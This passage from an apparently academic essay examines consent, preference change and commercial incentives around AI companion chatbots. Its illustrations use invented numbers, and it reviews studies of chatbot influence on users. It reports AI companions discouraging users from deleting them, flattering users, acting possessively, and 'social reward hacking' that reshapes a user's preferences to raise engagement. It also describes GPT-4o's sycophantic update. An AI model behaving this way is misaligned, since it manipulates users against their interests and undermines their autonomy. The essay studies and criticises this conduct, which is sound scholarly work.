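These cases are reasons not to push everyone in the same direction, but a companion can still ask questions. "Is there anyone you would like to tell about this?" would help Ana if she misses her sister, and would hardly bother the man with the hostile family. It would become a nuisance only if the companion kept asking every night after he had said no.

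### What valid consent would need

If Ana agrees to the help, it is no longer paternalism, because Dworkin's definition requires that the person has not consented. Her agreement counts only if she knows what the operator is trying to achieve, how it plans to do so and how she is likely to change, and if she has a real way to stop.

The aim is the easiest part to tell her. The operator could say in one sentence that the companion will encourage her to see more people. It should also mention any other purpose, such as keeping her subscribed.

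The method is harder to explain. Dworkin describes three degrees of openness about a nudge. In the first, people can see the thing that influences them, as customers can see where the salad is. In the second, they also know that somebody put it there on purpose and why, as smokers do with the warning on a packet. In the third, they also know how it works on them, as when an employer explains that it enrols staff in a pension automatically because people tend to stick with the default. Ana can see every message her companion sends, so she already has the first degree. Valid consent requires the third, because she might object to the mechanism. For example, she may welcome reminders but hate the idea of a machine that uses her wish to please.

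Bovens adds that announcing a type of influence isn't enough if people can't recognise particular instances. He doesn't require a sign next to each nudge, because nudges work best when people are unaware of them, but he thinks a watchful person should be able to spot each one. This is harder in a conversation than in a cafeteria. When the companion mentions Ana's sister, it could be following an instruction or just responding to something Ana said. Ana could tell which if instructed messages had a small mark beside them.

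This much honesty might not ruin the effect, though operators may fear it would. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. If explaining "I would be proud of you" to users would stop the sentence from working, operators have a reason to drop it.

Ana also needs to know how she is likely to change, much as a patient needs to know a drug's side effects. For example, she needs to know whether users like her enjoy human company more or less after six months, and whether they see themselves differently. The operator is in the best position to measure this. Even if it did, it could give her only averages, and she would be judging the change by values that the change might alter.

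To be free to withdraw, Ana must be able to turn off the encouragement and keep the companion, or leave altogether without the companion pressing her to stay. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Replika chatbots have dissuaded users from deleting the app. A user who must argue with her companion to leave it isn't meaningfully free to withdraw. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend letting users take records of the relationship with them, which would make leaving easier. But withdrawing stops only further influence. If a year with the companion has made Ana impatient with people, she will still be impatient after she deletes it.

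Accepting terms of service gives her almost none of this, whether or not it is legally binding. She accepts them before she is attached to the companion, when she can't tell what leaving it would be like. One click covers everything from billing to changes the operator hasn't thought of yet, and if she refuses any of it, she can't have a companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think terms-of-service notices are inadequate for changes to the underlying model, because the same update can annoy one user and leave another grieving.

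### Goals, settings and renewal

The simplest way for operators to improve how they ask for consent is to let users opt in to goals. Ana might tell the companion that she wants to ring her sister once a month, and the companion would remind her. Bovens sees little wrong with choosing your own nudger, just as he sees little wrong with rearranging your own fridge when you are on a diet. Because Ana names the goal herself, the operator needn't guess whether her family is safe or whether she wants company. But the users who most need encouragement may never ask for it. Operators also write the list of suggested goals, and could easily fill it with ones that require a nightly chat.

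Visible settings would show what the companion is currently trying to do, with a switch for each aim. Ana could use them to check her suspicions and change her mind at any time. But most people leave settings alone. Sunstein and Thaler report that enrolment in pension plans rose dramatically when employers enrolled staff automatically and let them opt out. Most users would likewise keep whatever default the operator chose for encouragement to see people, so in practice the operator would still decide for them. Settings are useful as a check on the operator, but a setting the user has never changed is poor evidence of consent.

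The operator could also ask users about their goals again every few months, since a user who wanted to practice conversation in January may have a boyfriend by June. But the companion may have changed the person who answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that asking someone again for her current preferences may not free her from an earlier influence, because she may say that she wants to stay as she is. For example, if the companion has taught Ana to prefer its company, she will happily agree to continue.

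Renewing consent would work better if the operator showed the user what she said the first time, next to what has happened since. A message such as "In March you wanted to see your sister every month, and since then you have mentioned seeing her once" would let her notice that she has changed and decide whether she minds. The company should ask for her consent itself, in plain words, rather than through the companion, because she may worry about hurting the companion's feelings.

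Of the three, opt-in goals come closest to valid consent, and settings add a way to opt out. Renewal is mainly useful for users who have drifted away from what they asked for. None of them resolves what an operator should do when Ana's earlier and later preferences conflict.

### Alignment with someone who changes

AI alignment means trying to make AI systems act on human goals or values. Developers usually specify what people want and then check whether the system provides it. Kirk and colleagues point out that this approach assumes people's wants are stable and form independently of the system. Neither assumption holds for a companion chatbot, because the relationship changes what the user wants and how she rates what she gets. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system while accounting for this mutual influence.

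They call one such failure social reward hacking. In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to get longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. A companion that made Ana feel that nobody else understood her, and then comforted her, would be creating a problem in order to solve it, much as the robot does.

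Kirk and colleagues then describe three dilemmas within one person, each connected with a psychological need. The first concerns competence and is a conflict between the user's present and future selves. If Ana asks the companion to write a difficult message to her sister, its help is useful tonight, but she may benefit more by next year if it has her write the message herself. The second concerns autonomy, and is how a user's choices can remain her own when the relationship keeps changing what she wants. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the companion's influence grows with the user's attachment. The third concerns relatedness. A companion can relieve loneliness, but it can also make people less able to tolerate the friction of human company. Since lonely people tend to become more attached to chatbots, they may come to rely on them more and more.

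The dilemma about autonomy seems to be the most basic, because an operator can't decide how to weigh Ana's comfort tonight against her confidence next year, or chatting against friendship, without deciding which of her preferences to follow.

Carroll and colleagues state this problem mathematically. Computer scientists often model a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). It learns to maximize the total reward. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. The reward becomes *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can get different rewards depending on her cognitive state when she evaluates it. If no way of acting is best under every θ she could reach, they call the problem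 normatively ambiguous.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" gives the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at –100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that goes by Bob's reaction at each moment will come out ahead from the third exposure, so it will convert him if it looks that far ahead. Going by his original preferences would protect him, but if he had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would pull him back whenever he began to have doubts. The paper also adapts a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it once he became one. A system that went by his original preferences would keep encouraging him to be a poet even after it had made him miserable.

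They compare eight objectives for a system to pursue, and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Having the system plan only one step ahead, for example, stops slow manipulation but still rewards clickbait. They suggest that training on human ratings resembles optimizing for the person's final preferences, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. This would help explain why such training encourages sycophancy.

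### Ana's ten evenings

Suppose Ana at first values an evening with people and an evening with the companion at 5 each. Ten evenings with the companion would leave her valuing an evening with it at 8 and an evening with people at 3. Ten evenings with people would do the reverse. The table shows the total value she would assign, under each set of preferences, to each way of spending the ten evenings. In the last row, she splits the evenings between people and the companion.

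| Ten evenings | Ana at the start | Ana after ten companion evenings | Ana after ten evenings with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with the companion | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| All with people | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Five of each | 50 | 55 | 55 |

Suppose an operator can steer a user towards either of two paths, and she initially scores both at 50. Whichever path she takes, she will later score it at 80 and the other at 30. Her approval in a later survey therefore can't show that the operator steered her the right way. Her original preferences can't show this either, because they favoured neither path.

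Scoring each evening by her preferences at the time makes things worse. If every companion evening raises her liking for the companion by 0.3 and lowers her liking for people by 0.2, and evenings with people do the reverse, then ten evenings of the same kind total 63.5, whether she spends them with the companion or with people. Alternating between the two gives only 51. An operator that trained its companion on her enjoyment at the time would therefore reward it for making her one-sided, in either direction. A companion that planned only one evening ahead would also make her one-sided. The two options would be tied at first, but after one evening with the companion she would value another at 5.3 and an evening with people at 4.8, and every later choice would go the same way.

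Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that allows a system to influence someone only if every self she could become would score the result at least as high as if the system had done nothing. What the rule permits depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose it means chatting without steering, and that Ana would then split her evenings. Steering her toward people fails the test, because the Ana who loves the companion gives that path 30 and the split 55. Steering her toward the companion fails for the same reason. Now suppose doing nothing means having no companion, and that Ana would then sit at home alone, which every Ana values at 2 an evening, or 20 in total. Every Ana scores both paths above 20, so both pass, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

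### Ways out

Many objective-list theorists would say that friendship is better for people than chat. Ana can reason this way about her own life, but an operator that does so on her behalf without asking is practising paternalism about ends, and it needs to be right about what is good for her.

A less contentious approach uses facts that don't depend on her values. An evening with the companion is worth 8 to her only while the operator stays in business and leaves the character unchanged. If there is a one-in-five chance that the companion will disappear, leaving her with evenings worth 3, the expected value of her evening falls from 8 to 7. Friends move away too, but seldom all at once. This difference slightly favours time with people, more so if the company is less stable. The argument wouldn't help a user whose family is a greater danger to her than the loss of the companion.

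Another approach is to judge a preference by how it arose and whether it lasts. Bovens doubts that a preference is genuine if it disappears when the nudges stop, like that of a fox who gives up on grapes he can't reach but returns to them when someone lowers the vine. An operator could stop all its prompts for a month and see whether Ana still prefers the companion. If she doesn't, the prompts were sustaining her preference. But habits often outlast whatever started them, so both later Anas might pass, and then the test wouldn't break the tie between them.

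Splitting the evenings has more to recommend it. No version of Ana scores the split below 50, while each of the other paths gets 30 from at least one version. She enjoys the ten evenings less than she would if she committed to one kind, but she can still choose either kind afterwards. This seems a sensible default for an operator that knows little about a user. However, it gives weight to the preferences of versions of Ana she may never become, and it doesn't help someone who has nobody to spend the other five evenings with.

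The best solution is to ask Ana at the start which person she would rather become. She may be indifferent between two ways of spending tonight and still know whether she wants to end up preferring a chatbot to her friends. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly. Her answer wouldn't prove that the path she chose was better for her, but it would give the operator her permission, which the later scores of 80 can't do. It is too late to ask this of someone who has already spent two years with a companion, and the nearest substitute may be what she said she wanted in her first week.

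## Commercial incentives and the grounds for trusting an operator

An operator can easily ask Ana which person she would rather become. But if she says she wants to see more of her friends, helping her could cost the operator a lot of money, depending on how it earns its revenue.

Operators earn money from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras such as virtual gifts. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, lists all three in its share prospectus. Character.AI relied mainly on subscriptions and advertising, and its bankruptcy has made the amounts public. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites the chief executive's sworn declaration that in August 2026 the company took in about $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, which it had begun selling only in mid-2025. It was still losing $8–9 million a month.

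### What each source of income rewards

An operator that earns money from advertising can show Ana more advertisements the longer she talks, so it has a reason to keep her up. It also has a reason to find out what worries her, because advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, think operators may go further and present paid recommendations as personal advice during the conversation. Ana would probably ignore a banner for sleeping pills, but she might listen if a companion that knows how badly she has been sleeping recommended them.

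A subscriber pays the same amount each month, however much they talk. PYMNTS reports in *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) that computing costs rise with every conversation. The most profitable subscriber is therefore one who keeps paying but hardly ever logs in. The operator then has no direct reason to keep users talking late into the night, but it does have a reason to make cancelling unpleasant.

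Operators that sell paid extras profit from users' closeness to a companion, or their wish for it. In Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app, users buy coins for gifts tied to an intimacy score, and subscribers move through the stages of a relationship faster. Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026) reports that the app took in $3 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous period, while downloads rose by only 74%. ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang charges 25 yuan a month and also sells story chapters and a currency called cat food. Its users spend only about 15 minutes a day on it, but according to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), it earned more than any other generative AI app on iPhones in China in the first quarter of 2026, and one user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months.

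Selling extras also gives the operator a reason to leave interactions unfinished. Muldoon and Parke describe companions that sent users unsolicited voice messages, with a note about how intimate it felt to send one. Users then had to pay to listen.

### What it costs to send a user to her friends

Suppose a user talks to her companion for 40 hours a month, and a nudge toward her friends cuts this to 25. If advertising brings in 10 cents an hour, the operator's monthly income from her falls from $4.00 to $2.50. (These numbers are invented.)

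Suppose she pays $10 a month instead and has a 90% chance of renewing, so the operator's expected income from her is $9.00 next month. If the nudge makes her feel that she is paying for something she hardly uses, the chance might drop to 88% and the expected income to $8.80. If she is grateful for the nudge, the chance might rise to 94% and the expected income to $9.40. Either change is much smaller than the $1.50 the operator would lose in advertising revenue.

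But a subscriber can keep renewing for many months. If the chance of renewal is *r* every month, the operator can expect *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r*/(1 – *r*) further payments, which is 9 when *r* is 90%, 7.3 when it is 88% and 15.7 when it is 94%. The table also includes an assumed computing cost of 5 cents per hour of chat, so a subscriber costs the operator $2.00 a month without the nudge and $1.25 with it.

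| | Chance of renewal | Next month's fee | Next month's fee, less computing | All future fees, less computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge, 40 hours | 90% | $9.00 | $7.20 | $72 |
| Nudge, 25 hours, user less keen | 88% | $8.80 | $7.70 | $64 |
| Nudge, 25 hours, user grateful | 94% | $9.40 | $8.23 | $137 |

An operator that considered only the next month would adopt the nudge in both cases, because the savings on computing would exceed any fees it could lose. One that looked further ahead would adopt it only if the renewal rate stayed above about 89%. Looking further ahead could lead even an operator funded by advertising to adopt the nudge. If the nudge raised the share of users who stay each month from 90% to 94%, the operator would get $2.50 a month for 15.7 months, or $39, instead of $4.00 a month for 9 months, or $36.

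Actual advertising income may be far below 10 cents an hour. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents an hour from subscriptions and could earn five times as much if they advertised as social media do. With 12 million users at two hours a day, Character.AI earned only about a third of a cent an hour from advertising. Rijo puts computing at 45% of the company's costs, or roughly $6 million a month, which is more than it earned from subscriptions and advertising together. An extra hour of chat therefore probably lost the company money, unless it led somebody to subscribe. A company in that position may still have an incentive to prolong conversations, because it can try to earn more from each hour. Character.AI's monthly advertising income rose fivefold in 13 months.

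The operator earns the same $10 whether a user renews because the companion is doing her good, because she has forgotten about the payments, or because cancelling would feel like abandoning someone. The subscription aligns the operator's interests with hers only in the first case, provided she could easily leave if the companion weren't doing her good.

The operator's commercial interests also diverge from users' interests when users recover. Suppose a nudge helps 20 out of 100 lonely subscribers find companionship. Half of those 20 cancel, and 95% of the other 80 renew. The operator keeps 86 subscribers, when it would have kept 90 without the nudge. The ten who cancelled got what they came for, but the operator has lost them as customers. Dating apps have the same problem, and word of mouth helps to solve it. If four of the ten each persuaded a friend to subscribe, the operator would be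 back to 90 subscribers. But fewer people will want to mention that they used to pay a chatbot for company than that they met their partner on an app.

### How approval turns into flattery

An operator can also create a harmful companion without intending to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

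OpenAI trains its models to give replies that score well on several measures, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users, like raters, sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The new measure and other changes had each looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main measure, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

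A small change in how much users' clicks count can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main measure gives the honest reply 8 and the flattering one 6, while clicks give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The two replies tie when clicks count for one third, so raising the weight from 30% to 35% would change the winner, even though the developer might think of it as a small adjustment.

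None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The company later called the release the wrong decision and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when test users were happy with the model.

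This was a general-purpose assistant, and OpenAI admits that it hadn't then made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. A companion's operator doesn't have that excuse, and it might take longer to notice the same mistake, because its users come for warmth and extra warmth looks like success. Renewals wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because they also measure approval. If Ana's companion tells her that the quarrel was all her sister's fault, she may click thumbs up, renew her subscription and never ring her sister.

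### Causes besides profit

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial incentives as one of eight possible causes of harmful behaviour in companions. Another is training toward the wrong target, such as engagement. A companion may act possessive, for example, because jealousy keeps users talking. But it may also have learned jealousy from fiction and online forums, or its designers may have wanted it to seem real. The user may even have asked for it, since Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues compare giving users whatever they want at the moment to handing a cigarette to someone who wants to quit.

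The other causes are less obvious. Software doesn't age or move away, so a relationship with it has no natural end. Companies redesign their products so quickly that they seldom see what a relationship is like after several years. And there are no settled customs for how a companion should behave, as there are for a teacher or a nurse. Knox and colleagues offer all of this as hypotheses for others to test, and took some of their ideas from science fiction.

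If they are right, even a charity could run a companion that pressed its users to stay. Removing the profit motive would still help, because the causes affect one another. A company short of money is more likely to rush its designs and to train for engagement. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest examining how an operator is organised, including its legal form and the metrics it uses to judge its staff. These metrics matter because a product manager whose bonus depends on chat time will find ways to increase it.

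They count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than she would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because Ana's companion could do her good on the whole and still harm her if a better design would have given her the same encouragement without the goodnight pleas.

### Selling intimacy to lonely people

Muldoon and Parke put more of the blame on the business itself. People turn to companion chatbots to feel less lonely, but a company earns more from users who depend more on its chatbot, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox" and its result "cruel companionship", after the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it.

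In Muldoon and Parke's account, the companion's constant affirmation becomes a habit that a lonely user depends on to steady her moods. The operator can change the character or introduce new charges without asking her, and only she can get hurt in the relationship. Because talking to the companion is so easy, she may also lose the skills that human friendship needs and end up lonelier than before. They reproduce Replika advertisements and accuse its operator of targeting lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma.

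One reply is that selling people something because they need it isn't exploitation. Opticians, for example, sell glasses to people who can't see well. Selling becomes exploitation if the seller makes the need worse or uses the buyer's desperation to charge her more. The locked voice messages look like the second kind. Experiments are needed to tell whether companions make loneliness worse. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that companions may relieve it for some people and that these dynamics don't affect every user.

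A companion chatbot can't return a user's care, but this is cruel only if the user gives up something better for the chatbot. A housebound widower who talks to one in the evening may be giving up only television. Others may use a companion to practice for human company, a benefit that Knox and colleagues also mention.

A company with an incentive to act against its users' interests won't necessarily do so. Therapists also earn more from patients who never get better, and most of them try to cure people anyway. Among companion apps, the audit of farewell messages found one wellness app that used no manipulative ones. But professional training and the risk of losing a licence help restrain therapists. The temptation Muldoon and Parke describe is real, and it is strongest where the operator earns money from users' time or gifts. A user needs some reason to think that her operator will resist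 it.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes how Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been annoyed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. For Baier, we trust someone when we leave something we care about in their power and count on their good will not to harm it. Ana relies on her operator to keep its servers running, but she trusts it when she tells the companion about her sister and assumes that nobody will use this against her.

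A company has no feelings, so its good will can only be that of the people who run it, and Ana has never met them. Baier also proposes a test that doesn't require knowing whether anyone has good will. Roughly, a relationship of trust is morally sound if it would survive each side learning what the other is counting on. The operator could tell Ana that it counts on her finding the conversations useful and lose nothing, but telling her that it counts on her guilt about leaving the companion alone would weaken that guilt. By this test, much of the income from gifts and goodnight pleas comes from a morally unsound relationship.

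Russell Hardin's account of trust, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), requires less. He thinks I trust you if I believe you have your own reason to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He calls this encapsulated interest, since my interests have become part of yours. Interests that merely coincide, like those of two passengers on the same bus, aren't enough. On this view, Ana could trust a company that cared only about money, as long as it wanted to keep her as a customer and would lose her by treating her badly.

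This is the best argument for subscriptions, but it covers only the interests whose neglect would make her cancel. She will notice if the companion becomes rude, but not if it is slowly making her less patient with people, so the company has no financial reason to prevent the slower harm. And since one customer is worth very little to a company with millions, it will look after what most of its subscribers care about, and the user with a violent family is in a small minority.

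Encapsulated interest also depends on the operator expecting to stay in business. In the worked example, a nudge that raised renewal to 94% was worth $65 more per subscriber in the long run, after computing costs. To an operator that expects to last only three more months, the same nudge is worth less than $4. That operator would earn more by making a subscriber feel guilty enough to buy one $5 gift. A company losing $8 million a month may well think this way before its users learn that it is in trouble.

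### Four conditions for an appropriate relationship

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) examines what would make a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. Five of its six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build such assistants. The paper takes four values from the ethics of human relationships and treats them as a minimum, leaving people free to decide what more they want.

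The first is benefit. A relationship needn't always do people good, but there is a presumption against one whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. The second is flourishing, by which they mean room to grow into the kind of person one wants to be. They separate it from benefit because a companion that always agreed with Ana might please her every evening and still keep her from ever questioning herself. The third is autonomy, which means acting on one's own motives. It requires free and informed consent from someone capable of deciding.

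The last is care, a commitment to meeting another person's needs. It demands most of the stronger party, who must be attentive to those needs and competent to meet them. An assistant can't care about anyone, so the obligation falls on the company. Manzini and colleagues think that a developer should at least protect users from harm if it has to end the service, and should not try to meet needs it isn't competent to meet.

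Operators have some commercial reason to satisfy the first condition, because users can tell whether they enjoy a companion and will stop paying if they don't. They have less reason to satisfy the second, since it may take years for anyone to see whether a user has grown. An operator that is closing has no renewals to protect, so it has no financial reason to care for its users when they need it most. Character.AI told its users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no buyer would run it, and linked to a page of support resources. Knox and colleagues propose that operators publish a closure plan at launch, which could include insurance to keep the service running for a time or a binding promise to release the code.

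### Fiduciary duties and shareholders

If self-interest isn't a sufficient ground for trust, the law could supply another. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty, like a doctor's or trustee's, to put another person's interests before one's own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that some online companies should owe such duties to their users. Companies that collect our personal data, much like doctors and lawyers, invite our trust and learn things that could hurt us, and we can't easily check what they do with that information. Balkin would ask less of these companies than of doctors and would let them earn money from data, but he would forbid them to win people's trust in order to abuse it.

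Balkin had companies such as Facebook in mind, and his argument seems stronger for companions. Ana confides in her companion because it behaves like a friend, which is not how people think of a search engine. Manzini and colleagues think the moral reasons for the duties of doctors and therapists plausibly hold for a developer whose users depend on it for something as basic as companionship, though they don't apply those duties directly to developers.

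A duty of loyalty would rule out the goodnight plea, which serves the operator's interests over Ana's. The duty's requirements in the sister case are less clear, because the law would have to define Ana's interests. In trust law, the document that sets up a trust states its purposes, so the trustee doesn't have to work out what a good life is. The goals Ana chose when she signed up could guide her operator in the same way.

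Lina Khan and David Pozen object, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that directors of an American corporation already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, what is good for shareholders is often bad for users, and its directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make the companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from changing their business models.

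In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin replies that directors' duties to shareholders assume that the company will obey the law. Directors may not dump poison in a river even if it would raise the share price. If the law required operators to be loyal to users, directors would have to seek profits within that limit. Many investment advisers already belong to companies with shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

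This answers the legal objection, but not the worry about business models. In the worked example, loyalty to a user who wanted to see more of her friends would cost an operator funded by advertising $1.50 of the $4.00 it earns from her, or 37.5%, which would give it a strong reason to look for loopholes. An operator funded by subscriptions would lose at most 20 cents of $9.00, so it would have hardly any reason to do so. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore a good argument against putting advertising in companions, but a much weaker one against fiduciary duties for operators funded by subscriptions.

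An operator could also choose a legal form that gives its directors more freedom. Directors of a public benefit corporation in Delaware, where many American companies register, must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue them for failing to, so Ana, who isn't a shareholder, can't.

A fiduciary duty would let a user sue the chatbot's operator, but only if she knew she had grounds. A patient who suspects her doctor can ask for her records and show them to another doctor. A chatbot user would need the operator's hidden instructions and the results of its tests on other users, so the duty would do little to protect her unless the operator also had to show these to an independent inspector.

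## Experiments on self-image, values and judgement

Users can only complain about changes they have noticed, and people are bad at noticing slow changes in how they see themselves. Researchers have begun to look for such changes by asking people the same questions about themselves before and after they talk to a chatbot.

There are good reasons to expect companion chatbots to affect how users see themselves. We learn what we are like partly from how others respond to us, so someone whose friends laugh at her jokes comes to think she is funny. In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger asks what happens when the responses come from a companion chatbot. She summarises the article in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, which begins with the benefits. Conversations with a companion are all about the user, so they can make her reflect on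 herself, much as a diary does. She may tell it things that are too embarrassing or repetitive to tell a friend. Its affirmation can make her more confident, and she can try out being a different sort of person without anyone judging her.

The risks come largely from the same agreeableness. A companion knows only what the user tells it. It can't watch Ana at work or ask her sister for the other side of the story, so if Ana is deceiving herself, it will probably reinforce the deception. If she is cruel to it, it won't get angry as a person would, and she may conclude that she did nothing wrong. Part of her identity also comes to depend on a company that can change the companion or shut it down. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable their companion is.

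This is an argument about what could happen, and we can't infer from it how large any of these effects are. Experiments can measure their size, at least for effects that appear quickly. The experiments so far have mostly studied general-purpose assistants, so they are indirect evidence about companions.

### Whether a chatbot's personality rubs off

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, had 92 American adults rate themselves on 20 traits, chat with GPT-4o, and rate themselves again. Twelve traits were flattering, such as cheerful, confident and loyal, and eight were unflattering, such as jealous, stingy and vain. Participants rated each trait on a slider from 0 to 100. A random half chatted about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half about impersonal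 ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The chats could last 5 to 15 minutes and took nine on average.

GPT-4o had no special persona. To measure its personality, the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times. Its average scores were 80 for enthusiasm, 87 for trustworthiness and 9 for jealousy. These self-ratings are useful whether or not a language model has a character, because participants who rated the chatbot after talking to it gave it a very similar profile.

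The researchers then measured how far each user's ratings were from the AI's. They took the difference between the two ratings for each trait, ignoring its sign, and added up the differences. If *u* stands for the user's ratings and *a* for the AI's, the distance is |*u*₁ – *a*₁| + |*u*₂ – *a*₂| + … + |*u*₂₀ – *a*₂₀|. The "degree of alignment" is how much this distance fell after the chat. Here is an invented example with three traits.

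| Trait | AI | User before | User after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 80 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Sincere | 90 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 15 |
| Charming | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 70 | 55 |

This user's alignment is 15. In the real experiment, the average distance over the 20 traits fell from 419 to 383 in the group that discussed personal topics, an alignment of about 36, or slightly less than two points per trait. (Li and colleagues treat the full length of the slider as 1, so their figures are a hundredth of these.) In the group that discussed impersonal topics, the distance fell from 455 to 438, a change small enough to be chance. If the topic made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would turn up about 3 times in 100.

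The paper's headline effect size of 0.51 sounds bigger than two points on a slider. An effect size divides a change by a measure of how much people vary. Li and colleagues got 0.51 by dividing the average alignment in both groups combined by how much alignment varied between people. When they instead divided the personal-topic group's shift by how much people differed in their distance from the AI, they got 0.22, which psychologists usually call small.

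People who chatted for more turns also aligned somewhat more, and people who aligned more enjoyed the chat more. Neither correlation shows which caused which. In the personal-topic group, participants' ratings also became more like one another's. The test for this treats 1,035 pairs of participants as independent, though the pairs come from only 46 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues worry that if millions of people talk to the same model, they may all come to see themselves in similar ways.

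### Other explanations for the shift

People may have moved closer to GPT-4o simply by feeling better about themselves, without taking on its personality. GPT-4o's ratings of itself are so flattering that almost anyone who thinks better of herself will move closer to them. Suppose the user in the table had only come away feeling better about herself and raised every rating by 5, to 45, 75 and 55. Her distances would be 35, 15 and 5, which also add up to 55. Her alignment would again be 15, although the AI's particular traits had nothing to do with it.

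Li and colleagues give the average ratings for each trait with both groups combined, which allows a rough check. On 16 of the 20 traits, GPT-4o rated itself more favourably than participants first rated themselves, so both explanations predict that participants' self-ratings would become more flattering. Ratings on 14 of these traits did, including all eight unflattering traits, where ratings fell. The explanations make different predictions only for generous, organised, affectionate and loyal, on which GPT-4o rated itself lower than participants did. Ratings on all four should have fallen if people were becoming more like the AI, or risen if they were just feeling better about themselves.

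| Trait | AI | Participants before | Participants after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | +0.4 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | +0.6 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | –0.8 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | –2.0 |

Two ratings rose and two fell, by amounts too small to draw a conclusion from. The larger changes in other ratings look like a change of mood. People rated themselves about five points more enthusiastic and three points more cheerful, and about six points less cranky and less hot-tempered. A pleasant chat with anyone might have the same effect. They also rated themselves six points less stingy, for which mood is a less obvious explanation.

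Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Someone who happens to give an unusually low rating the first time will probably give a more typical one the second time. This is a serious problem when researchers select people with extreme scores, but Li and colleagues didn't, so the people who drifted towards the AI for this reason should be balanced by others who drifted away. A related problem is harder to rule out: if practice makes users' answers more accurate, they can move closer to the AI's rating on average even though their views haven't changed. Suppose a user's settled view of her own charm is 50 and the AI's rating is 60. If her first answer misses her settled view by 20 in either direction, she is 30 or 10 away from the AI, or 20 on average. If her second answer misses by only 5, she is 15 or 5 away, which halves the average to 10.

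The ratings were noisy. Participants' two ratings of the same trait differed by almost eight points on average, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net movement towards the AI of little more than one point.

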